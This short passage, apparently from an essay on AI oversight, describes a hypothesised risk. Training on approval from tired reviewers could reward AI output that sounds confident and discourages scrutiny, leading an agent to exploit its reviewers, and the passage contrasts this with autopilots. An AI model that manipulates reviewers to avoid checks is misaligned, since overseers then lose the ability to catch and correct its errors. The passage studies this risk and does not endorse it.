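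An agent could come to exploit its reviewers without anyone intending it. Developers often train AI systems on people's approval, and a tired reviewer tends to approve whatever sounds confident. Mitchell and colleagues argue that training on those approvals could reward output that discourages scrutiny. This effect has been proposed but not measured. It has no parallel in the cockpit, because an autopilot did not become more persuasive each time a pilot failed to check it.
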